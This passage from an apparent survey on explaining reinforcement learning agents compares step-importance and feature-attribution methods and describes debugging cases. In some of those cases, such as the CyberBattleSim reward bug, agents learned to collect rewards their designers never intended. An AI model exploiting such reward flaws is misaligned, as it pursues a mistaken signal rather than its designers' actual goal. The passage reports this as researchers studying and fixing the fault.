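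In the corridor, randomising the fork lowers the expected return by 0.4, while randomising a randomly chosen step lowers it by 0.13 on average, so a method that selects the fork scores 3 and one that selects a gait scores 0. But if the developer randomises two neighbouring steps, every pair includes the fork, so every method scores 1. The measure can distinguish between methods only if the randomised stretch is short enough that a randomly chosen one can miss the important steps.

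Yu and colleagues kept the stretches short in their main comparison. They randomised one step in a cryptocurrency-mining task and in two simulated computer networks that the agent attacks, and 5% of the steps in driving and malware tasks. AIRS had the highest ratio in all five settings. Its lead was small in the network with a random layout:

| Steps chosen by | Change in return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
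| AIRS | 1,539 | 1.07 |
| Highlights (value function) | 1,491 | 1.03 |
| Attention | 1,487 | 1.03 |
| Chance | 1,444 | 1.00 |
| Trust (value function) | 1,421 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1,395 | 0.97 |
| Smoothed gradient | 1,346 | 0.93 |

Five of the eight methods did worse than chance there, including integrated gradients, with a ratio of 0.96, and linear regression, with 0.97. The steps found by the best method mattered only 7% more than arbitrary ones. Either most steps in that network matter about equally, or none of the methods can identify the ones that matter more. A one-step search would show which is true, but the ratio doesn't.

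Yu and colleagues then randomised more steps. With six steps randomised in the mining task, where episodes last 15 steps, or 30% of the steps in driving, every method's ratio fell below 1. They suggest that a long stretch of random actions ends episodes of these tasks early wherever it falls. That would explain ratios close to 1, but a ratio below 1 means that the selected steps did less damage than arbitrary ones. One possible reason is that an early crash loses more of the driving reward than a late one, so a method that selects late steps is at a disadvantage whether or not those steps are important.

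The correlation filter in AIRS also contributes to its results. Yu and colleagues applied the same filter to every method. When they removed it in the mining task, every method's ratio dropped quickly. In the driving task, only AIRS depended on the filter in this way. The ratio therefore measures each method combined with the filter, and a developer who uses a method without it can't expect the same result.

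### StateMask's results in ten games

Cheng and colleagues first check whether the masked agent performs as well as the original. The gap, given earlier as roughly 5%, averages 5.17% of the original return over ten games and ranges from 0.00% in CartPole to 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu.

The perfect 0% result in CartPole is hard to interpret without the share of steps masked, because a mask that never changes an action also gets 0%, and nothing in the training objective encouraged masking in that game. The percentages are also hard to compare between games because they depend on how losses are scored. Suppose a win scores 1 and masking cuts an agent's win rate from 40% to 34%. The return falls by 15% if a loss scores 0, but by 60%, from −0.20 to −0.32, if a loss scores −1. The ten games include both kinds of scoring.

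In the replay test, Cheng and colleagues explained 500 episodes per game, set K to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps, and repeated the experiment three times. StateMask had the best fidelity score in every game at every setting. Its advantage over EDGE was large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes.

They also ran a version of the test as an attack, in which they forced the agent to act randomly at the highest-scored steps and recorded how far its win rate fell. The results, in percentage points, are easier to interpret than differences of logarithms:

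| Game and share of steps randomised | EDGE | V alone | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong, 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| StarCraft II, 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| StarCraft II, 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

At 10%, StateMask clearly finds more damaging steps in Pong. At 30%, all four methods cause the same collapse in StarCraft II, and three of them do in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. Yu and colleagues ran into the same limit. The comparison also has no row for randomly chosen steps, so it doesn't show how much of the 70-point drop under EDGE in StarCraft II came from choosing steps well.

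EDGE's result in You-Shall-Not-Pass depends heavily on the experiment, so neither of the two results below measures its accuracy in general. Guo and colleagues attacked a runner at the 30 steps that EDGE most often marked as important across 2,000 winning episodes, and the runner's win rate fell by 35 points. It fell by 29 to 34 points when four other methods chose the steps, and EDGE's lead was within the spread between runs. When Cheng and colleagues tested EDGE at 10% of steps, the drop was less than 3 points.

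Guo and colleagues' attack has one advantage over their replay test. It uses steps learned from one set of episodes to disrupt new ones, so an explanation method can't succeed by fitting chance details of a single recording.

### Stability and computing time

An explanation that changes whenever the developer retrains the explainer isn't much use, even if each version passes the replay test. Yu and colleagues trained each explainer ten times from different random starting points and measured the average distance between the step scores. Linear regression was the most stable, followed by AIRS and attention. Integrated and smoothed gradients were the least stable, especially in the long driving and malware episodes. Both methods add randomness when computing the explanation, on top of the randomness in training.

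Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. Linear regression gives every episode the same scores, and scores read from a fixed value function never vary, but either set of scores can be wrong. As a simpler check when debugging, the developer could count how often the ten explainers select the same step.

The time that a method takes depends on the length of the episodes. Yu and colleagues measured these totals for explaining 500 episodes, including any training of the explainer:

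| Task | Steps per episode | AIRS | Highlights (value function) | One-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | 15 | 144 s | 57 s | 1,075 s |
| Network attack, chain layout | 100 | 194 s | 390 s | 7,690 s |
| Malware | 500 | 225 s | 322 s | 97,106 s |
| Driving | 1,000 | 791 s | 1,054 s | 512,176 s |

Training accounts for nearly all of the time AIRS takes. Once trained, it explained the 500 driving episodes in 26 seconds. For a single episode, though, the search takes only about two seconds in the mining task and just over three minutes in the malware task, and there is no learned explainer to test.

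### Separating the effect of an action from chance

The replay test compares a new return with the recorded one. But the policy and the environment may both involve chance, so the return can change even if the randomised action made no difference.

In one corridor episode, the arrow and the mark agreed, but the agent turned the wrong way, as it does one time in ten, and got a return of 0. The developer replays the episode with a random gait at step 1 and lets the policy finish. The agent now turns correctly with probability 0.9, so the return changes by 0.9 on average. If she randomises the turn instead, the return changes by only 0.5 on average. In the episodes she most wants to explain, the test therefore ranks the harmless gait above the turn.

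She can correct this by also rerunning the episode from the same point with the recorded action, letting the policy finish, and comparing the average return with the average after a random action. At step 1 both averages are 0.9, so the gait has no effect on the return. At step 2 the recorded turn always gives 0 and a random one averages 0.5, so the comparison correctly shows that the choice at the fork matters.

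In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) used this comparison to test how reproducible replay results are. The agent was a language model doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Zhang tried the recorded action and four alternatives at each of 172 steps from 43 episodes, running 16 continuations per action. Zhang then repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

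The sizes of the effects in the two experiments agreed fairly well (correlation 0.74), but their order agreed much less (rank correlation 0.33). When the first experiment used one continuation per action instead of 16, both correlations were 0.24. The rank correlation probably rose less because a few steps had large effects in both experiments, while the many steps with little or no effect changed rank by chance. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

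Steps within the same episode kept their order better, with a median rank correlation of 0.60. Zhang could compute the correlation for only 29 of the 43 episodes, because in the others one experiment showed no differences between the steps. The results come from one agent in one simulator, and a game with less randomness would need fewer replays. Still, a developer with 16 replays per action should treat a large effect as a finding and ignore the ranking among small ones.

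### The sign of the effect

Guo and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all take the absolute value of the change in return. Yu and colleagues say they do this to find the steps that contributed most to the result, whether those steps helped or hurt.

In the corridor, a random turn lowers the return by 0.4 at a fork where the mark and the arrow agree and raises it by 0.4 where they disagree. Both forks score 0.4, because the score ignores whether the change is a loss or a gain. The developer needs to know that the agent's decision helped at the first fork and hurt at the second before she changes anything.

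Yu and colleagues took the five states that AIRS most often selected as critical in the mining task and made the agent choose a different, random action whenever it reached one of them. The average reward rose by 0.187 and 0.271 for two of the states, so the agent's own choices there were worse than random ones. The reward fell by 0.443, 0.240 and 0.064 for the other three. In a network attack, replacing a single action at a selected step turned a failed episode into a complete takeover.

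A good absolute score can't rule this out. Cheng and colleagues report that StateMask also had the highest fidelity for four agents that played below their best, three of them taken from halfway through training. Its high fidelity shows that StateMask found steps where random actions changed the result, but not whether the agent was winning or losing at those steps.

The remedy needs no further replays, because the existing ones already contain the sign. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the criticality of a step as the expected reduction in return when the agent acts randomly for n steps from that point. With n = 1, the two forks score +0.4 and −0.4. With n = 2, the first gait also scores +0.4 or −0.4, because the random steps now include the fork. A larger n therefore makes it harder to tell which step was responsible. According to the paper, estimating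 criticality takes repeated simulations of the future and is usually too slow to do while the agent runs.

### Redundant and offsetting steps

Suppose a door opens if the agent presses a button at step 20 or step 80, and the policy always presses it at both. A random action presses it half the time. Randomising the action at only one of these steps doesn't lower the expected return, because the other press still opens the door. Randomising both actions leaves the door shut a quarter of the time, so the expected return falls by 0.25.

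A one-step search gives both presses a score of 0. StateMask can randomise one press without reducing the reward, but then it has to leave the other alone, so it will probably mark one as critical and the other as unimportant. Which one it marks as critical may depend on how training began. Even an explanation that correctly marks both would fail the replay test. The two steps aren't next to each other, so the test randomises a run that contains only one of them, and the reward doesn't change.

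Randomising steps together solves this problem, but opposite effects can then cancel out. Suppose a corridor has two forks, and each correct turn earns a reward of 1. The mark and the arrow agree at the first fork and disagree at the second, so the expected return is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Randomising both turns gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is also 1. The test therefore finds no effect, although randomising either turn alone changes the expected return by 0.4. Keeping the sign of the change doesn't help, because the total change is zero.

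The developer therefore has to randomise steps both separately and together. Shapley values, described earlier for features, combine the results. The members of the group are now time steps, and v(C) is the expected return when the policy controls the steps in C and the rest are random. Each button press gets

$$\phi = \tfrac12\,(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12\,(1 - 1) = 0.125$$

and the two forks get +0.4 and −0.4. The obstacle is cost, since an episode of 200 steps has $2^{200}$ possible sets. If she first narrows the search to five suspicious steps, there are 32 sets, and 100 replays of each would take 3,200 runs.

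### Grading a method on its own training objective

StateMask is trained by replacing actions with random ones and observing the return, which is the same intervention the replay test uses. EDGE and V aren't trained this way, so it isn't surprising that StateMask does best. The result is useful if the developer wants to know where random actions would do damage, but it is weaker evidence that StateMask finds the decisions she should correct.

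*MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which applies masking to several agents at once, goes further in this direction. Its training objective contains a term for fidelity:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathbb{E}[m], \tau\big) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{fidelity}}$$

The researchers also chose the masking threshold τ partly by its fidelity. In Connect 4, they tried five thresholds, which gave fidelities from 0.83 to 0.91, and adopted the one that gave 0.91. A high reported fidelity therefore shows that training and tuning worked, but a fair comparison with other methods would need a test that wasn't used for either.

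One such test is to try to rescue failed episodes. For 30 failures, Zhang used each of several scores to choose one of four steps at which to change the action. Zhang then used one set of replays to find the best alternative action at that step and a second, independent set to measure how often it succeeded. For two of the scores, the new action raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action.

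Zhang then applied the same procedure to steps chosen at random. Choosing steps with the two scores improved on this by only 3.3 points, with an uncertainty interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Trying several actions and keeping the best one clearly helped, but the experiment was too small to show that choosing steps by score worked better than choosing them at random.

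## Using both: which features matter at the steps that matter

The developer now has two partial explanations of the corridor agent. The lamp has the highest score of any feature, but it influences a step that doesn't affect the return. The step scores single out the fork but don't show what the agent responded to there. She can combine them as follows:

1. Rank the steps of the episode by how much the return depends on the action.
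2. Compute an observation map at the few highest-ranked steps.
3. Turn the map into a claim that could be false, such as "the agent turns left here because of the floor mark".
4. Change that feature in what the agent receives at that step, and leave the corridor itself alone.
5. Let the policy finish the episode, repeat this many times, and compare the average return with the average from replays with the original observation.

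A random action lowers the expected return by 0.4 at the fork but doesn't change it at the other two steps, so she starts with the fork. At a fork with a left arrow and a mark, the mark scores 0.80 and the arrow 0. When she hides the mark, the agent turns left with probability 0.1, and the expected return falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Hiding the lamp at step 1 makes the agent walk slowly but leaves the expected return at 0.9. About twenty replays of each version would be enough to detect a difference as large as the mark's.

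Ranking the steps first also reduces computation. Computing blur maps for every frame of a 2,000-frame video takes about half a million network runs, while computing them for only the ten highest-ranked frames takes 2,560.

The fourth step is to change what the agent receives, because changing the corridor itself can give a misleading result. Suppose she reverses the arrow on the wall, and the correct branch switches with it. The expected return falls from 0.9 to 0.1, as it did when she hid the mark, even though the agent ignores the arrow. If she reverses the arrow only in the agent's observation, the return doesn't change.

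### Why the return needs its own measurement

It might seem enough to find a critical step and read off the top feature there. A short formula shows why it isn't. If the developer changes feature f at a single step, and the agent has no memory, the expected return falls by

$$\Delta_f = \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid o) - \pi(a \mid o_{-f})\big]\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The term in brackets is the feature's effect on the action, which observation-based explanations measure. Q is the value of each action, and its differences determine whether the step is critical. For the mark, the sum is 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 0 = 0.8. For the lamp, it is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, because both gaits have the same Q.

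With three or more actions, both parts can be large while the sum is zero. For example, suppose a fork has three branches, two with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The agent always takes one of the good branches and chooses between them by the colour of a sign. A random turn would lower the expected return by a third, so the step is critical. Changing the sign's colour always changes the turn, so the sign gets the highest possible score on the map, but the return stays at 1 because the agent still takes a good branch.

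The procedure also inherits the faults of the step ranking. If two steps are redundant and a one-step search scores both 0, the developer will never look at either. The procedure can also fail when the agent has memory. An agent that saw the mark at step 1 and remembered it would turn the same way when the developer hid it at step 2, so she would have to hide it at step 1 as well.

### Shapley values for performance

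Hiding one feature at a time can miss redundant features. Shapley values share the credit among them, and can divide up the return just as they divide up an action's probability. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, worked out how. In their method, SVERL, the value of a feature set C in state s is the expected return when the agent sees only the features in C at s and sees everything elsewhere:

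$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G \mid s_t = s\big], \qquad \mu(a \mid s') = \begin{cases} \pi_C(a \mid s) & \text{if } s' = s \\ \pi(a \mid s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy has no rule for acting on part of an observation, so they use its average behaviour in states that look the same on the visible features:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

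To estimate $v_s(C)$, a developer can draw a past state that matches the current one on the features in C and sample the action the policy would take there. She then takes that action in the current state, lets the policy continue, and averages the return over many runs. The Shapley formula for actions turns these values into one score per feature.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extends this into three separate explanations. The first explains *behaviour*, the probability of an action. The second explains *outcome*, the average return the agent gets, which features affect only by changing what the agent does. The third explains *prediction*, an estimate of that return, such as the output of a value network. To explain a prediction, the developer hides features from the estimator while the agent still sees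 everything.

In their example, a car follows road signs. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The sign's arrow makes the car turn right, so the arrow gets credit for the behaviour but none for the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return there is 9 if the car can see the sign and 4 if it has to guess. If the car uses only the arrow, the arrow gets credit for the full 5-point difference.

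The three explanations also differ in the corridor. The table assumes that the lamp is lit half the time, half of all forks point left, and the developer draws hidden features independently. It uses the value network described earlier, which learned to output 0.9 at every fork and also outputs 0.9 at step 1.

| Feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, step 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
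| Floor mark, step 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Arrow, step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mark scores 0.40 here and 0.80 in the direct test because Shapley values compare the marked fork with an average fork, while the direct test compares it with a fork that has no mark.

The column of zeros shows how badly value-function scores can mislead someone who wants to explain performance. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues found the same thing in noughts and crosses. An optimal agent playing a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is 0 in every position and no square helps to predict it. But when the agent must block a line, it would lose if it couldn't see the opponent's two marks, and those marks get the highest outcome scores.

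Behaviour scores for the best action can also mislead. In one grid maze, the agent's x-coordinate contributed more than its y-coordinate to the probability of the best move. But the two contributed equally to the return, because knowing x also made the worst move more likely. This follows from the formula for $\Delta_f$, since the return depends on the probability of every action.

### Reading the scores

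The method for filling in hidden features matters as much here as it did for actions. Beechey and colleagues prefer to draw their values from states that match the visible features. In the corridor, this would again split the credit equally between the arrow and the mark, so a developer looking for shortcuts should draw the hidden features independently of the visible ones.

A feature can also get a negative score when the policy has no fault. In the 2023 experiments, one game had a taxi collect a passenger and then drive to a destination, and the destination had a negative outcome score before the pickup. The policy was optimal, so hiding the destination alone could not have raised the return. The negative score came from feature sets that included the destination but not the passenger's location, which made the taxi more likely to drive to the wrong place. A negative Shapley value is therefore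 evidence of a fault only if hiding that feature alone raises the return. At a corridor fork with a mark and a right-pointing arrow, the return does rise, from 0.1 to 0.9.

In their 2025 paper, the researchers correct their earlier misreading of some scores, in which they had swapped the taxi's x and y coordinates. They also warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms, and they recommend extra checking, with an example from a small Minesweeper game. Unopened squares that hid mines got negative outcome scores, possibly because seeing such a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To check this, the researchers computed each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square. The contributions were positive, as this explanation required.

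That game had 16 features and about 175,000 states, reportedly near the limit for exact calculation. Ten features form 1,024 feature sets, so replaying each set 100 times would take 102,400 runs for one step. Hiding the ten features one at a time would take 1,000 runs, plus 100 with nothing hidden.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace most of this work with trained networks. One network learns the policy's average action when some features are missing. A second learns the expected return for any combination of explained state and hidden features, which would otherwise require a separate estimate for each. A third outputs the Shapley values $\hat\phi_i$ directly, and learns by minimising

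$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v_s(C) - v_s(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s)\Big)^2\Big]$$

over many states and feature sets. A final correction spreads any remaining error equally over the features, so that the scores add up to the full change in return. The method suits a developer who wants explanations throughout training, because the networks can keep learning as the policy changes. For a single critical step, she would probably do better to replay it with a few features hidden than to train three networks and then check them.

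### Matching rewards instead of actions

For images, a learned mask is more practical than Shapley values over thousands of pixels. Most such masks keep whatever the agent needs to repeat its action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep whatever it needs to earn the same reward. Their network produces a mask m, and the frozen policy acts on the masked frame. The training objective is

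$$\max_m \; -D\big(R(s, \pi(s)),\, R(s, \pi(s \odot m))\big) \;-\; \alpha \|m\|_1$$

where D measures the distance between the two rewards and the second term keeps the mask small. The environment provides no gradient from rewards back to actions, so they train the mask network by reinforcement learning. It also has to return to the same state for both actions, which again requires a simulator.

They give two arguments for matching rewards rather than actions. In one, a car has to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 avoids it equally well and earns the same reward, but a mask that must reproduce the exact angle will keep details that make no difference to safety. This argument is sound. In the corridor, a mask that matches rewards can drop the lamp, which a mask that matches actions must keep.

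The other argument uses two tasks with falling balls. In one, an agent that moves right earns a reward for catching a ball, while in the other it loses reward for the same move because it should have avoided the ball. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent might move right either to catch the middle ball or to get away from the left one. Because the action is the same, they argue, matching actions would produce the same map for both tasks.

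If the two agents are different networks, they may take the same action on this frame and still respond differently when the developer edits it. For example, removing the left ball might stop the avoiding agent from moving but have no effect on the catching agent. An action-based map would then highlight different balls for the two agents, even though it doesn't use the reward.

Suppose instead that both agents respond identically to every possible frame. Their action-based maps must then be the same, and rightly so, because the policies are the same. The difference lies in what the environment pays for. Matching rewards doesn't necessarily reveal it either. If one task's rewards are exactly the negatives of the other's, then with squared error as the distance,

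$$\big((-r) - (-r')\big)^2 = (r - r')^2$$

so the training objective is identical and so is the best mask. The argument succeeds only when one policy faces two reward functions that differ by more than their sign. For example, one task might pay only for the middle ball and the other might charge only for touching the left ball. Each mask could then drop the ball that had no bearing on its reward. The action-based map would still show which balls the movement depended on, which is what a developer needs to predict how the agent will move when the balls are somewhere else.

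The driving experiments by Yang and colleagues are stronger evidence. In the simulator Duckietown, a mask trained to match actions highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line. The reward-matching mask mostly highlighted only the right white line. They then removed each line and measured the return over 100 random seeds. The agent did about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line, and far worse without the right line. This is the same kind of check as the last step of the combined procedure, and it supports the reward-matching mask.

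Yang and colleagues call the attention to the yellow line "redundant", but their results suggest it helps to reproduce the agent's exact steering. When they removed the line, actions on masked frames differed more from actions on full frames, and when they added two more yellow lines, the difference shrank. The line is therefore redundant for the return but probably not for the action. They also retrained the agent on roads without a yellow line and found that the action-matching mask still highlighted one. They take this as proof that the highlighting is irrelevant, but a network that has never seen a yellow line may well react to one. They accept that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do, and hope the two approaches will complement each other.

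In Atari games, the two kinds of mask performed similarly. When the agent saw only what the mask kept, it averaged 2,802 points in Enduro with reward matching and 2,755 with action matching. In Space Invaders, it averaged 738 with reward matching and 740 with action matching.

The basic method compares only the immediate reward, so it can miss relevant features when rewards are delayed. If the agent received the corridor's reward at the exit, one step after the turn, every turn would earn 0 at the fork. A blank mask would match that reward perfectly, and the floor mark would disappear from the explanation. Yang and colleagues also describe a version that compares the total reward over the next K steps. With K = 2, it would include the reward at the exit, but a developer has to know roughly how long the delay is to choose K.

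### What the action is expected to bring

None of these scores describes what the agent stands to gain. A developer may know that a feature caused an action and that the action mattered, and still not know whether the benefit was speed, safety or something else. Reward decomposition splits the action-value function into one part for each component c of the reward:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

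Earlier versions required changes to the agent's training. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, instead train a separate neural network to predict the parts for a controller that is already trained. They replay recorded network conditions in a simulator, sometimes forcing an exploratory first action, and use the rewards that follow as training data.

One controller chooses the quality of each chunk of a streamed video. Its reward combines picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. In two situations with similar histories, it chose medium quality in the first and high quality in the second. LIME listed much the same features for both choices in both situations, namely recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the buffer. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause a large stalling penalty in the first situation but not in the second.

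Patel and colleagues suspect that other feature-based methods would fail in the same way, but they tested only LIME, and observation-based methods can offer more than a list of important features. The developer could copy values from one situation into the other, one feature at a time, until the controller's choice changed. This would identify the difference the controller responded to, while CrystalBox would show the rewards expected from its choice.

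On recordings held out from training, CrystalBox predicted every reward component more accurately than two methods that sampled possible futures, for the controller's own actions and for alternatives. Each prediction took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for sampling. Patel and colleagues also used CrystalBox to adjust a controller that lowered video quality even when conditions looked good. The predictions showed that the stalling penalty dominated these decisions. These drops in quality became rarer when they reduced the penalty's weight from 100 to 25 and then to 10.

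A decomposed value still combines everything that will happen after the action. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split it by time instead. For any outcome o, such as a reward or an event, they predict its expected value h steps ahead:

$$F_h = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, o_{t+h} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\big]$$

When the outcome is the reward, the discounted forecasts $F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \gamma^2 F_2 + \dots$ add up to the action's Q-value.

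The method learns the total outcome up to each horizon, then subtracts neighbouring totals to get the outcome at each step. When the outcome is an event, this difference is the probability that the event happens at that step.

The forecasting method was tested on a version of the taxi game with limited fuel and occasional traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off at about step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and reaching the passenger only from about step 18. A developer could see the fuel level at which the policy changes its plan, which a single Q-value would not show.

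The forecasts are less reliable for actions the policy didn't choose. Ruggeri and colleagues compared the forecasts with exact values and found very small average errors, but the largest error in the probability of a drop-off was 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for the others. For ordinary movement, the largest errors were 0.28 and 0.78. Developers should therefore use replays to check a comparison between two actions before relying on it.

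Both kinds of forecast describe what is likely to follow from an action, whether or not the network computes anything similar when it chooses. In the corridor, they would show the same expected reward for walking fast and walking slowly, so only the lamp's score explains why the agent walked fast.

### Choosing a method for a question

Developers will often care most about the three questions that remain. One is which action would have been better. Replays and forecasts can compare alternatives, but they assume that the agent follows its old policy afterwards, so a better route can look worse because the policy hasn't learned to finish it.

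The combined procedure also doesn't show what in the training data caused the behaviour. It shows that the agent relies on the mark, and the developer may notice that the mark always appeared with a left arrow in training. To show that this coincidence caused the reliance, she would have to train another agent on data where the mark doesn't always appear with a left arrow.

The developer also cannot tell how the policy will act in states she hasn't tried. Beechey and Şimşek's proof that their networks can recover exact Shapley values, for instance, covers only states the policy visits. A mark of a different colour might affect the corridor agent in the same way or not at all, and she has to put one in the corridor to find out.

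| Developer's question | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which features drove this action? | Observation map, followed by an intervention on the feature | The action may not affect the return |
| Which steps decided the return? | One-step search, StateMask or another step score | Doesn't identify the features involved |
| Does using this feature help or hurt here? | Hide it from the agent at a critical step and measure the return | Can miss redundant features |
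| How much does each feature contribute to the return? | Shapley values for performance | Cost, and the choice of what replaces hidden features |
| What must the agent see to keep its reward? | Reward-consistency mask | Misses delayed rewards if K is too small |
| What kind of gain does this action bring? | Reward decomposition, such as CrystalBox | Needs a reward with meaningful parts |
| When will the gains and losses come? | Temporal Policy Decomposition | Large errors for some unchosen actions |
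| Which action would have been best? | None of these; replays can compare specific alternatives | Assumes the old policy afterwards |
| What training data caused this behaviour? | None of these; retraining on changed data can test a suspected cause | Cost of training again |
| How will the policy act in unseen states? | None of these; the developer has to test it there | Covers only the states she tries |

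## Finding and repairing a fault

The corridor developer knows that her agent follows the floor mark instead of the arrow, and that the turn at the fork determines the return. Now she has to decide what to change. In published debugging cases, people have mostly used heat maps to recognise a wrong cue and step scores to choose where to resume training. The most convincing repairs came when a step score led someone to read the reward function and find a mistake in it.

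### Cues the agent should not have used

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur maps on a fault they had created. They added a few pixels to each Atari frame to show which action a strong agent would choose, then trained new agents to copy that agent. The new agents could do well by using the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents saw random hint pixels, so they had to use the rest of the frame. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed that the first group relied mainly on the hint.

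The maps were useful here because nothing in the agents' play suggested a fault. A row of hint pixels obviously doesn't belong in the game, and developers can repair the fault by removing the pixels and training again, but a shortcut made of ordinary game objects is harder to recognise.

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the height of that paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents had learned to depend on the opponent's paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent, a high-scoring agent could no longer catch the ball. The agent's heat maps had looked sensible because a person would expect a good player to watch the opponent.

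The researchers discovered the dependence on the opponent's paddle by using another kind of agent, which chooses its actions based on a readable list of objects and the relations between them. They repaired the fault by deleting the opponent from the list. The developer of an ordinary network has no such list, but she could hide the opponent during part of the training. She would first have to suspect that the agent relies on the paddle, and a heat map gives her little reason to suspect this.

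In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the inside of a network that played CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. They summarised a hidden layer as a small number of features, several of which responded to recognisable objects such as saws and enemies. They used integrated gradients to measure how those features affected the agent's outputs. They then edited the weights to blind the agent to one kind of hazard, and, as they had predicted, it failed more often because of that hazard.

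This is stronger evidence than a plausible heat map because it includes a successful prediction about behaviour. But the edit created a fault instead of removing one, so it shows only that the researchers had found the right part of the network. They also found the features harder to interpret in agents trained on fewer levels. Those agents had seen less variety and were probably more likely to have learned shortcuts, so the method may work least well on the agents developers most need to check.

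A developer can also compare maps across training runs, as Beylier and colleagues did with the bricks in Breakout in a November 2025 study. If one object receives a growing share of the highlighting, the developer has reason to alter that object and test the agent before training finishes. The study's results also suggest that giving the agent a smaller store of past experience might repair the fault.

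### Mistakes in the reward

CyberBattleSim is Microsoft's simulation of an attack on a company network, in which an agent tries to take over one machine after another. Yu and colleagues noticed that AIRS sometimes gave its highest score to an unremarkable step in the middle of a failed episode. When they replaced the action at such a step with a random one, the agent took over the whole network. They then read the original episode and saw that the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled.

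Yu and colleagues could not tell from the scores why it did this, so they examined the reward function. They found that the simulator left the time penalty out of the total reward and rewarded the agent for attacks between two machines it already owned. The policy had learned to collect rewards the developers had never meant to offer, so correcting its actions one at a time would have left the underlying fault in place.

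Yu and colleagues changed the reward function and trained new agents with otherwise identical settings. These are the average attack success rates over 500 runs:

| Reward function | Chain layout | Random layout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Cost of time added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| No reward for attacking owned machines | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both changes | 99.7% | 92.5% |

In the chain layout, either change was enough. In the random layout, adding the penalty for time accounts for nearly all the improvement. Yu and colleagues suggest that removing only the unintended reward left the agent with too few rewards to learn from, because that layout has more kinds of vulnerability to search through. The drop from 80.5% to 78.5% may also be due to chance. If each run counts as a success or a failure, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, ignoring differences between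 training runs.

A developer who tried only that change, and only in the random layout, could easily have concluded that the diagnosis was wrong. Microsoft acknowledged both reports and labelled them as enhancements to the simulator.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar mistake while testing RICE on an agent that alters malware to evade a detector. The agent repeated the same action several times in a row. The environment paid a similar reward for each repetition, but RICE's mask network gave a high score only to the first. That mismatch led the researchers to the formula for the reward at each step. If $c_t$ is the detector's score after step t, the original and corrected rewards are

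$$r_t = c_0 - c_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_t = c_{t-1} - c_t$$

Suppose the first action lowers the detector's score from 0.9 to 0.6, and repeating it twice leaves the score at 0.6. The original formula gives a reward of 0.3 for each of the three actions, but the corrected formula gives it only for the first.

Most of the intermediate rewards were also close to zero, so Cheng and colleagues multiplied them by 3. A new agent trained with both changes had a success rate of 72.0%, up from 42.2%. They don't report the effect of each change separately. Keeping the faulty reward and retraining the agent with RICE raised the success rate to only 57.5%.

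In both cases, the useful clue was that the step scores disagreed with what a person or the reward function implied. An observation map would have been less helpful because it could have shown which part of the network diagram led the agent to attack a machine, but not that the attack was pointless. However, someone watching the failed episodes might also have noticed the repeated attacks, and neither group of researchers tested whether developers find such mistakes faster with step scores.

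### Overriding the policy at chosen steps

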